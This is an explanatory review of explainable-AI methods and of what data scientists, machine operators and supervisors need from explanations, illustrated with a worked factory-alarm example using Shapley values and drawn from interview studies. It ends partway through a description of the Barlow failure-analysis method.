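# What data scientists, operators and supervisors need from explanations of AI predictions

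## What is an explanation of an AI prediction, and who receives it?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods for explaining why an AI system produced an output, or how the system behaves in general. Most of the field now deals with machine learning. A programmer can point to a rule written by hand, but a machine-learning model draws its rules from data, and in a large model those rules are millions of numbers that nobody can read. Hospitals, banks and factories act on the predictions of such models. A nurse who gets a warning that a patient is deteriorating, a loan officer who sees a credit score, or a machine operator who hears an alarm may want to know why before acting. The people who built the model may also want to know why, though usually for other reasons.

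Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a framework for describing explanation methods, found that writers disagree about how interpretability relates to explainability. Some think a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain it, some think the reverse, and others use the two words interchangeably. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, avoid this dispute by counting any technical means of making AI understandable to people as an explanation. By that definition, whether an explanation succeeds depends on the person who receives it. Zhong similarly notes that two people can take different meanings from the same display.

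### One alarm, three people

An invented example makes this concrete. A factory machine has two sensors, one for vibration and one for temperature. These are the model's features, meaning its input variables. Let v be 1 when vibration is high and 0 otherwise, and let t be 1 when temperature is high and 0 otherwise. The model computes the risk of a breakdown as

risk = 0.10 + 0.30v + 0.20t + 0.15vt

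and an alarm sounds when the risk is above 0.50. The last term is an interaction. It adds risk only when both readings are high, as it might if heat made a shaking bearing wear faster.

| Vibration | Temperature | Risk | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 0.10 | no |
| high | normal | 0.40 | no |
| normal | high | 0.30 | no |
| high | high | 0.75 | yes |

One night both readings are high, the risk is 0.75 and the alarm goes off. This matters to an operator, a supervisor and a data scientist. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (Heider, Stegherr and colleagues, 2022) describes people in these roles at REHAU, a German manufacturer of plastic products that was planning an AI assistant for its production lines. Operators run the machines and would deal with the assistant throughout their shifts. Team leaders supervise a group of operators and step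 in when neither an operator nor the colleague on the next line can solve a problem, while production managers are responsible for the whole plant's output. Both are supervisors in that they are responsible for other people's work. Data scientists choose the data, check the sensors, maintain the models and have to deal with the problem when the assistant performs badly.

When the model predicts 0.75, the operator has to decide whether to stop the machine. The supervisor has to find a mechanic or justify an hour of lost production to someone higher up. The data scientist wants to know whether 0.75 was a sensible prediction.

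The data scientist also has to consider nights when no alarm sounded. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) observes that people using systems that forecast breakdowns rarely need an explanation of a normal case, which seems right for the operator. But suppose the machine breaks down with high vibration and normal temperature after the model predicted a risk of 0.40, too low to trigger the alarm. The operator had no alarm to ask about, but the data scientist must go back and examine the case.

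### Sharing out the credit

The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. With both readings normal, the risk would have been 0.10, so vibration and temperature together account for the other 0.65. The formula assigns 0.30 to vibration and 0.20 to temperature. The remaining 0.15 is hard to attribute because it appears only when both are high, so it belongs to neither alone.

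Cooperative game theory's standard answer to this problem is the Shapley value, which was designed to divide a team's winnings among its members. A feature's Shapley value is how much it raises the predicted risk when it is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added one at a time. With two features, there are two orders.

- Vibration first: it takes the risk from 0.10 to 0.40, a rise of 0.30. Temperature then takes it from 0.40 to 0.75, a rise of 0.35.
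- Temperature first: it takes the risk from 0.10 to 0.30, a rise of 0.20. Vibration then takes it from 0.30 to 0.75, a rise of 0.45.

Vibration's share is the average of 0.30 and 0.45, which is 0.375. Temperature's share is the average of 0.35 and 0.20, which is 0.275. These shares and the baseline of 0.10 add up to 0.75, so the explanation accounts for the whole prediction. Each feature receives half of the interaction between them.

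For a model with M features the same idea gives feature i the share

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the prediction when the model has only the features in S to go on. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i.

SHAP, the most common tool built on this idea, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a baseline plus one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The baseline and the numbers must add up to the prediction. A missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present,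 its number must not fall. Calculating exact Shapley values can take a lot of computation, since twenty features already have more than a million subsets, so SHAP usually estimates the values or uses the structure of a particular kind of model. LIME, another widely used tool, makes small random changes to the input and fits a simple linear formula to the resulting predictions. Lundberg and Lee showed that with its usual settings LIME does not recover the Shapley values, and its numbers may not add up to the prediction.

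The calculation above started from a machine with both readings normal, but SHAP starts from the model's average prediction over a set of background data, which somebody has to choose. That choice matters a good deal on a factory floor. Suppose the machine stands in a hot hall, where temperature is high in 90% of the background readings and vibration is high in 10%, independently of temperature. The average prediction is then about 0.32, and the same averaging from that starting point gives vibration 0.398 and temperature 0.028. The model and its prediction haven't changed, but temperature now contributes almost nothing to the explanation because high temperatures are normal in that hall.

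A data scientist who knows about baselines will read this attribution correctly. An operator could easily conclude that cooling the machine is pointless, even though, according to the model, a normal temperature would lower the risk to 0.40 and stop the alarm. The attribution shows why this prediction differs from a typical one, not what would change it. Zhong therefore treats the background population as something anyone interpreting a SHAP result has to know.

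### Other explanations of the same alarm

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different prediction. For example, if the temperature had been normal, the risk would have been 0.40 and the alarm would not have sounded. Normal vibration would also have kept the alarm off, with a risk of 0.30. Even this tiny model has two possible counterfactuals, so someone must decide which to show. With dozens of sensors, a program has to search for the smallest change, which requires a formula for measuring the size of a change. In what-if exploration, the user does the searching by changing one or more inputs and seeing how the prediction changes.

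A reference-based explanation shows another case alongside the current one. The screen might show that both readings were high on the same machine last March and that the mechanic found a worn bearing, or it might show the vibration trace from a healthy day. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues) describes explanation by example as a form that subject-matter experts have traditionally favoured. The reader has to judge whether the two cases are really alike, which an operator with ten years on the machine can probably do but a new operator perhaps can't.

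Uncertainty is different from risk. The figure of 0.75 is already a probability, but the model might have learned it from four thousand similar readings or from only four. An uncertainty display can show this difference as a range. A range of 0.70 to 0.80 is entirely above the alarm threshold, so the alarm is well supported. If the range is 0.40 to 0.95, part of it falls below the threshold, and the operator has a reason to inspect the machine before stopping it.

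An attribution for tonight's 0.75 is a local explanation because it concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. A global summary of the alarm is that it sounds only when both readings are high, and that vibration counts for more than temperature. The four-row table is better because it leaves nothing out. A large model doesn't fit in a table, so its global summary has to be an approximation. The usual method, which Liao and Varshney describe, is to train a small decision tree or set of rules to imitate the large model and then show people the imitation.

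### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

The alarm needs no imitation because anyone who can do arithmetic can read its formula. People can also read small decision trees, short lists of rules and small linear formulas directly. They cannot read deep neural networks or large collections of trees this way, so developers add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method such as SHAP or LIME produces after training. Liao and Varshney point out that a readable model can be about as accurate as an opaque one when the data are well structured and the features are meaningful, although people often assume it must be less accurate.

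How many rules a model can contain and still be readable seems to depend on the reader. The assistant planned at REHAU was to consist of if-then rules, and Heider and colleagues asked staff how many it could contain. Two interviewees put the limit at 15 to 20 rules for a process engineer who wants to study the whole model for one machine with eight adjustable settings. Two members of the data department considered 30 to 100 rules highly complex even for data scientists. For operators, the total hardly mattered as long as only a few rules, up to four by one account, applied to the situation in front of them. These are the opinions of a handful of people at one company.

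A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Fidelity, also called faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. For example, the rule "the alarm sounds when vibration is high" disagrees with the alarm model in only one of the four situations, when vibration is high and temperature is normal. If that happens in 2 of every 100 readings, the rule matches the model 98% of the time. It is a good rule of thumb for an operator in a hot hall, but it fails on the readings that matter most to the data scientist, including the silent breakdown described above. Liao and Varshney report a long-standing objection that post-hoc methods, being approximations, inevitably leave out some corner cases, which are rare inputs on which a model is likely to fail.

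High fidelity doesn't make a prediction right, either. Suppose the temperature sensor has jammed and reads high on a cool machine. The model outputs 0.75 and the attribution faithfully assigns 0.275 to temperature, but the alarm is false. EXPLAIN, a European research project on AI for mines, pulp mills, power plants and electronics factories, encountered confusion between faithful explanations and correct predictions in practice. ITEA's *explain guidebook human centered explainable ai for process industries* advises companies to evaluate the model and its explanations separately, and adds that designers distinguish between the two but operators often don't. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues, 2023), which describes software designed for the project, proposes a component that tracks explanations once a model is in use. It would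 measure their fidelity and their stability, meaning how much they shift when the input changes slightly.

### Explainable to whom?

The idea that different people want different explanations is older than machine learning. In the late 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers built expert systems, programs that applied rules obtained from specialists in fields such as medicine and geology. According to Preece and colleagues, the builders soon found that they needed explanations both to test the systems and to win users' trust. An expert system could print a trace of the rules it had applied, but developers often found the traces hard to follow, and users understood little of them because the program's steps did not resemble an expert's thinking. Some researchers rebuilt the rules so that specialists would recognise the reasoning, but by then the boom in expert systems was nearly over, and few people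 adopted the approach.

Deep learning brought the question back. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that nobody should ask whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom, and listed six roles:

- creators, who build or own the system;
- operators, who give it inputs and receive its outputs;
- executors, who make decisions on the strength of those outputs;
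- decision-subjects, whom the decisions affect;
- data-subjects, whose personal data went into the training;
- examiners, who audit or investigate the system.

One person can hold several roles. In the factory alarm example, a machine operator who may stop the line alone is both operator and executor, while one who has to call the shift leader first is only an operator. In Tomsett and colleagues' example of a bank loan, the employee who talks to the applicant is the operator, and the senior staff who set the lending policy are the executors. Tomsett and colleagues thought that creators need to see the system's internal workings as well as its explanations, but that an executor who never interacts with the system would gain little from seeing them.

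Preece and colleagues then sorted people by motive instead of position. Developers want quality assurance, which covers testing, debugging and robustness (how well a model keeps performing when inputs are unusual, noisy or changed). Theorists want to understand how neural networks work. Ethicists want fairness and accountability. Users want help deciding whether to act on an output or justifying what they did. Preece and colleagues also noticed that developers, theorists and ethicists, rather than users, write nearly all the literature on explanation.

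The same five researchers wrote both papers, so the two lists should not count as independent findings. The six roles came from discussing scenarios, and Preece's team gave its own view of which community prefers which technique, while admitting that it risked overgeneralising. Neither list came from a study of people at work.

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and sorted the people involved with a model into three groups. Model builders design, train and test it. Model breakers, such as domain experts, product managers and auditors, know the subject well enough to notice when the model is wrong, whether or not they know machine learning. Model consumers are the end users, such as doctors, bank representatives and engineers who predict machine failures.

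The builders in these interviews looked for cases where the model was unsure or behaved oddly, ranked features by importance to check that the ranking was plausible, and spent much of their time comparing versions of a model. Many had tried LIME or SHAP to find out why a model went wrong on a particular case, but they were uneasy about both. One data scientist in finance got very different results from LIME on each run.

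Their reports about consumers were quite different. A data scientist in healthcare had learned from doctors that a ranking of 200 features was useless, and that the prediction had to come with the five things doctors always look at. Sales staff at banks wanted to know what would turn a refused loan into an accepted one. A researcher who worked on oil pumps explained that stopping a pump costs money and the manager will ask why, so the person who stopped it can justify the decision if the model identifies the failing factor. That person and the manager correspond to the operator and the supervisor in the alarm example, and here the operator has to pass the explanation on to the supervisor.

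The study is good evidence about builders but weaker on consumers, because 17 of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, whom the researchers found through acquaintances and then through those people's contacts. Most of its evidence about end users consists of builders' beliefs about them. Heider and colleagues' study has a similar gap, because its four main interviewees were two managers who had once been operators and two members of the data department, all answering on the operators' behalf.

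Comparing the lists of roles shows another weakness. Faubel and colleagues divide roles into three groups, and they count machine operators and site supervisors together as end users but process engineers separately as domain experts.

| Role list | Data scientist | Operator | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsett and colleagues | creator | operator, sometimes also executor | executor |
| Preece and colleagues | developer | user | user |
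| Hong and colleagues | model builder | model consumer | model consumer |
| Faubel and colleagues | data scientist or ML engineer | end user | end user |

Every list separates data scientists from the other recipients. Only one puts supervisors in their own category, which it bases on who makes the decision.

### The claim

From this history, many people in the field have come to take for granted that engineers, meaning data scientists and others who build or maintain the model, need low-level diagnostics that show in detail where and why the model fails. On this view, operators and supervisors need high-level reasons for a prediction, a way to explore alternatives, and a way to report errors and have those reports acted on.

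Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, drew an early distinction between what users and developers need from explanations of image recognition. An ordinary user might be content with a smoothed picture that roughly highlights the important region, while a developer may want to see every pixel, including those that counted against the answer. Faubel and colleagues distinguish people by the questions they ask. An engineer asks "how" in order to find where to debug, while a pulp-mill operator whose system recommends an unexpected action asks "why not" the action they would have chosen.

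Recent papers repeat the division, often without testing it. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of AI in manufacturing, says that data scientists can interpret the output of SHAP and LIME but that operators can rarely act on it. *XAI-Arena* (2026) instructs language models to grade explanations as either a developer hunting for failures or an end user who wants something clear and simple. Because the instructions assume this preference, the experiment can't show whether real end users have it.

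Other papers divide the groups differently. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) groups operators with auditors, as people who may need evidence about the whole system over time, and assigns explanations of single decisions to end users. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a study of weather and climate models, describes different needs within one group. A farmer deciding when to plant may need a local explanation of one forecast, while a government setting water policy may need a global view of the model. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues against grouping people by role at all.

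*Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) separates the evidence in an explanation from the way someone communicates it to a particular reader. For the alarm, "vibration 0.375, temperature 0.275" and "mostly the vibration, made worse by the heat" give nearly the same evidence in different words. If all readers need much the same evidence and only the wording should change, a factory can compute one explanation and phrase it three ways. The claim that data scientists, operators and supervisors need different explanations implies that the evidence should differ too. The data scientist would need things the operator has no use for, such as the silent breakdown at 0.40, and the operator would need things no attribution contains, such as what happens to the risk if the machine cools down.

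## What do data scientists need to know about a model's behaviour?

Degen, Min and Nagaraja (2025), in *How to explain it to data scientists?*, tried to list the evidence that data scientists in particular need. They interviewed twelve practitioners at Siemens, the engineering company where all three researchers work. Each person was interviewed twice, first between August and December 2024 and again in January 2025, for at least an hour each time. All twelve had selected data and trained, tested and tuned models, and had 3 to 36 years of industrial experience.

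The interviews concerned an imagined system that would build, deploy and maintain machine-learning models almost by itself. The data scientist would set the objectives and accept or reject the system's proposals. Explanations would therefore cover the system's recommendations about models, such as which one to use, and only indirectly cover predictions about a machine.

Data scientists needed explanations for two tasks. The first was choosing a combination of data set, model type and model settings. For the factory alarm, the system might offer the simple formula, a decision tree trained on the same readings, and a neural network trained on two more years of data. The second was maintaining models already in use. When a model starts to perform badly, the system proposes a cause and a remedy, such as modifying or replacing the model.

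For each task the researchers asked what a data scientist would need to see in order to understand

- how the system arrived at its proposal;
- why it made this proposal;
- whether the proposal is valid;
- how well the proposal will work in future.

The team, which included two data scientists, first answered this question mostly with scores. In their answers, the system would discard the combinations that missed the objectives, score the rest and pick the highest. The high score was both the reason for the choice and the evidence that it was valid. A separate number for the similarity of future data indicated how well the model would keep performing. The team drew these answers as two diagrams of metrics and rankings and asked the twelve practitioners what was missing.

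### What the practitioners added

The data scientists wanted to see what was behind the scores. To build a model, they asked for the raw data, the steps that cleaned and transformed it, and facts about the data set, such as how balanced it was and whether any of it was synthetic. Balance matters a great deal for an alarm, because if only one reading in a thousand precedes a breakdown, a model that never sounds the alarm is right 99.9% of the time.

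Two people said robustness metrics were missing. Another wanted access to the simulated cases on which the system had tried each model, and wanted them to include out-of-distribution data (data unlike the training data). Others asked to see interim results so they could stop an unpromising search early.

For maintenance, participants asked for real-world data showing that a symptom existed. One suggested grouping symptoms into patterns across devices. Suppose a model's F1 score, a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases, drops every Monday from six to nine in the morning. The data scientist might inspect the industrial computer if only one is affected, but if three are affected at once, a shared cause is more likely, perhaps a hall that has cooled down over the weekend. Another participant wanted to know what a repair would cost, how long the machine would be down, and what it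 would cost to do nothing.

In the second round, the researchers showed revised diagrams with sketches of a user interface and asked which groups of content would help with each of five purposes. Twelve people took part, so a group could receive at most 60 selections. For building a model, the ranked combinations received 36 of the 126 selections, and the detailed description of each combination received 31. For maintenance, the ranked remedies received 41 of 153 selections, past cases supporting each remedy received 32, and simulations of each remedy received 30.

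People whose job is to pick from a ranked list will want the list, so the top scores partly reflect the design of the imagined system. The responses about past cases are more informative. Ten of the twelve chose past cases as a way to see why one remedy was better than another, while nine chose the ranking itself.

Degen and colleagues also conclude that an explanation should be a causal story that runs from the context to the symptom, its cause and the remedy. One participant had proposed that order, and another complained that causal links were still missing from the revised version. But the causal chain as a separate item received only 7 of the 153 selections. Perhaps people like the order but have no use for a separate display of it, since most of the chain's content appears elsewhere in the diagram, but the counts aren't enough to confirm this.

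Participants then ranked the five purposes, leaving out any that had no value for them.

| Purpose of the explanation | Mean rank (1 is best) | Ranked it first | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason: why the system made this proposal | 2.2 | 4 | 0 |
| Prediction: how well it will work | 2.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Comparison: why it is better or worse than another | 2.9 | 2 | 0 |
| Trust: whether to trust it | 2.9 | 3 | 2 |
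| Accuracy: how accurate it is | 3.2 | 1 | 3 |

Reason ranked highest overall, though only four people put it first. Three people ranked trust first and two rejected it. Of those two, one called the choice an objective task and the other thought that the point was to understand. Three people rejected accuracy, but one of them said only that it would be determined later in the life cycle.

For each task, eleven of the twelve agreed or strongly agreed that the content would help a data scientist decide with confidence, and one was neutral. Some who agreed still had reservations. One would analyse the data set for errors anyway, and another pointed out that the true cause of a fault might be one the system had no information about.

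This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same twelve people had just told the researchers what to put in. The paper gives no ratings for the first version, so we can't tell whether the revision raised them. The researchers recruited through their personal networks at one company, and five of the twelve had no experience of maintaining a model. Most importantly, nobody used the system, so the study shows what experienced people expect to need, and they could be wrong. Degen and colleagues acknowledge that they reused participants and relied on interviews, and they suggest usability tests as a next step.

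### Facts from outside the model

The data scientists wanted facts about the application and the hardware as well as low-level diagnostics. In the revised diagrams, every group of content except one draws on three areas: the application (lighting, dust, the speed of a conveyor belt), the computing system (processors, network, operating system) and the AI itself (data, model, metrics). The researchers found this somewhat surprising, although Degen's earlier studies of other roles had produced a similar mixture.

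Once a model is in use, data scientists need to know about changes in the conditions around it. For example, a model that inspects photographs of circuit boards for defects might become less accurate because someone changed the lamps, sped up the conveyor or upgraded the operating system. None of these is a feature of the model, so feature attributions cannot identify them. In the alarm example, a technician might fit a new temperature sensor that reads five degrees too low. As with the jammed sensor, a faithful attribution would not reveal the fault, and the data scientist would need the maintenance log.

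An operator probably already knows about the lamps and the conveyor. One participant said that data scientists are not experts in the application and should discuss any proposed remedy with someone who is. Here data scientists need some of what operators know, and a display that showed them only model internals would leave out things they asked for.

Requests in the first round suggest that these facts matter. Two people asked for evidence from the application, three wanted to specify hardware and software requirements, and one wanted a description of the conditions under which the model was supposed to work. The second-round counts don't measure how much these facts matter, because participants selected whole groups that mixed all three areas.

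### Where in a model's life people use explanations

For *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023), who also worked at Siemens, asked 36 people about current practice as well as expectations. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes each, and 21 of the interviewees worked for Siemens. The number of data scientists was almost certainly 11. The paper's text gives 19, but that is the total for everyone in industrial automation, and both the paper's table and Siemens' white paper on the same interviews, *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023), list 11. The other interviewees included managers, sales staff, safety engineers and academic researchers.

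The two Siemens studies together give a list of the information data scientists want at each stage. An explanation method would provide some of it, but much of it is ordinary documentation and measurement.

| Stage | Information wanted |
|---|---|
| Data | raw data and how it was cleaned; balance, variety and amount; synthetic data; wrong labels; bias |
| Modelling | permitted model types and hardware; important features; effects of the model's settings; interim results |
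| Evaluation | causes of particular errors; robustness; rare and out-of-distribution cases; differences between test results and simulated production; strengths and weaknesses |
| Deployment | speed and computing cost; operating conditions; whether the people who will use the model understand it |
| Monitoring and maintenance | symptoms, with place and time; changes in the plant, hardware or data; likely causes and how certain they are; urgency; cost and effect of each remedy |

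At the data stage, the team trains a first model, uses explanations to find out which features it relies on, and checks how well those features are measured before collecting more data and repeating the process. Interviewees also expected explanations to help find bias and wrong labels.

Researchers have developed other methods for this stage that practitioners seldom use. One approach asks how a prediction would have differed if a single training example had been missing. For a model f trained on data set D, the effect of example z on the prediction for input x is

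effect of z = f(x; trained on D) − f(x; trained on D without z)

Retraining a model once for every example usually takes too much computation, so influence functions estimate each example's effect without retraining, although the estimates can be unreliable. Another approach reuses the Shapley value, this time to divide credit for the model's performance among the training examples. Either method might lead the alarm's data scientist to a breakdown recorded against the wrong machine. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) warns that work on tracing predictions to training data could repeat a habit of building solutions before asking users what they need. It therefore begins with interviews with six machine-learning developers.

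During modelling, most of the data scientists wanted to know how their models reached decisions, but explanation methods gave them little help in choosing a type of model or its settings. They found explanations more useful when talking to domain experts, who can say whether a feature makes sense. For these conversations, interviewees preferred explanations to descriptive statistics, as long as the explanations used terms the expert already knew. A data scientist without access to a domain expert can need months to build up the knowledge.

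Data scientists used explanations most when evaluating models. Those in favour of explanations already relied on LIME and on methods that highlight the important parts of an image, and they used these to debug a model as a whole, trace particular errors and look for root causes. Decker and colleagues cite 50 earlier interviews, in fields such as finance, insurance and content moderation, which also found that machine-learning experts used explanations to trace errors. This agreement from outside Siemens makes debugging the best-supported use so far, though it doesn't show whether debugging with explanations finds real faults.

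Some data scientists in the Siemens interviews used no explanations. They looked only at performance metrics and tested the model as a black box, because they doubted that explanation methods could handle complex models and disliked the assumptions behind them. Even those who were enthusiastic about explanations lacked help in deciding whether the model was ready for use, which was the decision that mattered most to them. An explanation may show that a model relies on sensible features, but the model can still fail when conditions in the plant drift from those in the training data.

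Data scientists also tended to dislike taking responsibility for their models, because they found the models hard to test and the risks hard to understand. Interviewees repeatedly said that explanations could relieve some of this burden. That is reasonable if an explanation exposes a weakness that somebody then repairs, but the factory gains nothing if it only makes the data scientist feel better about signing off.

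On deployment, the interviewees mostly described obstacles. Many explanation methods need a lot of computation, and few people in a plant can interpret the results. Some said the methods worked on images but not on other kinds of data, although the white paper reports impressive academic results on tables and time series. The model's inputs may also mean little to the people who work with it. Decker and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from a raw signal over time but is explained in terms of frequencies. This would suit the vibration sensor, since a mechanic may well recognise a worn bearing by its frequency but see nothing in the raw trace.

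The evidence on monitoring and maintenance describes hopes more than practice. Interviewees disagreed about whether to monitor the model, the data, or only a business measure such as throughput. If only a business measure were monitored, nobody would examine the model until production suffered. Interviewees also disagreed about who should do the work. Some named operators and service technicians, while others thought only data scientists could manage it.

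They did list many requirements. An explanation should give the type, urgency and root cause of an error, show how certain the result is, reveal shifts in the data, recommend an action and show what would happen if nobody took it. The twelve practitioners asked for much the same two years later, which is encouraging, but both groups came largely from the same company.

Few methods exist to meet these requirements. One idea is to track explanations over time. A factory may not learn for weeks whether a prediction was right, but it can compute an attribution immediately. If temperature used to account for a tenth of the average prediction and now accounts for half, something has changed, and the data scientist can investigate before errors accumulate.

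Current methods are even less able to identify root causes. Siemens cautions in its white paper that they can identify the factors that led a model to its output, but not causal relationships in the data. An attribution for the silent breakdown explains why the model predicted 0.40 but not why the machine broke, and a causal chain from symptom to remedy needs both explanations.

The white paper is more positive about explainability than the interviews it is based on. It states that explainability benefits all tasks, but also reports that manufacturers have not yet put it fully into practice. Siemens sells tools for monitoring and debugging models and advertises them at the end of the white paper. The academic paper is more cautious, but it has no quotations and doesn't give the number of people who held each opinion, so a reader can't tell whether "many developers" means six people or all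 eleven.

### Use and non-use outside Siemens

More recent interviews in a different industry found even less use of explanation algorithms. Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff who work on article recommendations at nine news organisations. None of the organisations explicitly reported using an explanation algorithm for any purpose, although one interviewee thought the engineers on the team probably used whatever they liked.

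They debugged largely by hand. One engineer checked what the model recommended to a few users. Another looked at a user's past behaviour and at the most similar users. Several inspected a map of how the model positions articles, and one noticed that sport formed a clear cluster while everything else was scattered. They were trying to answer a data scientist's questions without the methods researchers had designed for that purpose. Their main complaints were about data and infrastructure, which explanation methods can't fix. A bad article recommendation also does much less damage than a stopped production line, so they may have had less reason to investigate.

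People who do use explanation methods use them for more than debugging. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of the methods about a recent project. Twenty had wanted to understand patterns in data, twenty to increase trust, and eighteen to debug a model. The number who wanted to increase trust seems to conflict with the two Siemens practitioners who rejected that aim, but a data scientist may produce an explanation to win a client's trust without personally needing it for that purpose.

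The survey also suggests data scientists need information about the explanations themselves. Fifteen of the 34 did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not tested whether it was faithful to the model or assumed it was. Only ten had chosen their method because rigorous research supported it, while eighteen cited ease of use or good documentation. Thirteen had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Even so, 26 said the methods had helped at least moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

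### Evidence for and against a prediction

If data scientists use explanations mainly for debugging, those explanations should include everything debugging requires. Samek and Müller think developers may need to see every pixel, including those that count against the model's answer, because only complete information shows in detail how a model works or malfunctions. A simplified picture leaves out some of that information, and nobody knows in advance which part will reveal the fault.

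The silent breakdown shows why negative evidence matters. The model predicted a risk of only 0.40 from high vibration and a normal temperature. With the hot hall's readings as background, the Shapley calculation starts from the average prediction of 0.324. It also uses the model's average predictions when only the high vibration is known (0.715) and when only the normal temperature is known (0.13).

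- Vibration first: it raises the risk from 0.324 to 0.715, a change of +0.392. Temperature then lowers it to 0.40, a change of −0.315.
- Temperature first: it lowers the risk from 0.324 to 0.13, a change of −0.194. Vibration then raises it to 0.40, a change of +0.27.

The averages are +0.331 for vibration and −0.254 for temperature, and adding them to the baseline gives 0.40. A simplified display that listed only the factors raising the risk would show high vibration, but not why the alarm didn't go off. The negative number shows that the normal temperature greatly lowered the model's estimate of the risk. The data scientist can then check whether the temperature sensor was working and whether the training data contained any cool machines that broke down.

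Samek and Müller add that an explanation always answers a particular question. A developer who is tracing an error usually wants to know why the model predicted no alarm when there should have been one, rather than why it predicted 0.40. Samek and Müller base this argument on how the methods work and did not test it on developers.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. The researchers watched 23 data scientists (12 experts and 11 novices) use SHAP plots to explore data on Titanic passengers and a model that predicted who survived. The experts started from the data, formed hypotheses, and used SHAP mainly to check them. They preferred dense displays, such as plots of how the prediction varies with a feature and tables of counterfactuals, and one expert called the bar charts too simplistic. The novices moved quickly to the model's output and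 took SHAP's explanations of it as true. They preferred the bar charts because they found the dense plots cluttered.

The experts wanted full detail, but the case for it doesn't hold for all data scientists. On ten questions about the model and its explanations, the novices averaged 81% and the experts 74%, a gap small enough to be chance in groups of this size. The novices had studied the plots more closely than the experts, who had skimmed them. The study also represented industrial debugging poorly, because the data set is a standard exercise and all the participants, including the experts, were between 21 and 30.

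The experts wanted to know how SHAP calculated its numbers, which more detail would not have explained. Without that knowledge, many stopped using the tool and wrote their own code. Several also saw signs in the plots that the model had overfitted to unusual passengers, but blamed SHAP. Only two of the twelve recognised that the plots had revealed a problem with the data or the model.

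## Do diagnostic explanations help engineers find corner cases and improve robustness?

A model can have high overall accuracy and still fail on most cases of one kind. Suppose a factory tests a model on 10,000 cases, of which 200 come from machines that have just started cold after a weekend. The model is right on 96.1% of the ordinary cases and 40% of the cold starts. Its overall accuracy is

0.98 × 96.1% + 0.02 × 40% = 94.2% + 0.8% = 95.0%

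Cold starts make up 2% of the cases but account for 120 of about 502 errors, or 24%. Choosing a model by its average accuracy can favor one that does even worse on cold starts. A rival model that is right on 96.5% of ordinary cases but only 25% of cold starts has a slightly higher average, 95.1%. If a hard winter raises the share of cold starts to 20%, the first model's accuracy falls to 84.9%, even with no change to the model.

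If the factory records which machines started cold, engineers can find this without an explanation method by measuring accuracy separately on that slice (a subset of the data with something in common). A corner case is harder to find if nobody thought to record it.

### Grouping the errors

Slice discovery algorithms search for such groups automatically. They turn each case into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar cases, then cluster the cases by these numbers and by whether the model got them wrong. The engineer sees perhaps twenty photographs on which the model did badly and has to work out what they have in common. If they all show stop signs in snow, the company can collect more snowy photographs or delay using the model where it snows.

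People's descriptions of where a model fails may be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students with some machine-learning experience to describe groups of photographs in which a model had failed to detect trains, giraffes, broccoli and other objects. Some groups came from two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on other photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general.

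| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

These figures cover the 136 of the 180 descriptions for which the researchers found enough matching photographs. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

A description that fitted the photographs well was no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the description, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. Suppose a model misses 30% of trains in all weather conditions. An algorithm that searches for errors that look alike may return twenty missed trains in snow, and "trains in snow" describes them perfectly. But the algorithm has left out the 70% of snowy trains that the model detects, which is the same share as in other weather.

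Participants also disagreed about what they saw. Three people described each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups from the two algorithms. A team could use these disagreements by collecting several guesses and testing each one. Several participants asked to see more photographs to check their guesses, but the study's display did not allow this.

### Finding the feature that goes with failure

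Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, tried to leave less to guesswork. Their method, Barlow, takes visual features from a second model that has learned to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input. People tend to find the internal features of such a robust model easier to recognise than those of an ordinary network. Barlow then works on one class of image at a time:

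1. It records how strongly each feature of the robust model responds to each image.
2. It keeps the 20 features that give the most information about whether the model under test fails.
3. It trains a small decision tree, with at most three levels, to predict failures from those features.
4. It keeps the branches that have a high error rate and contain a large share of the errors.

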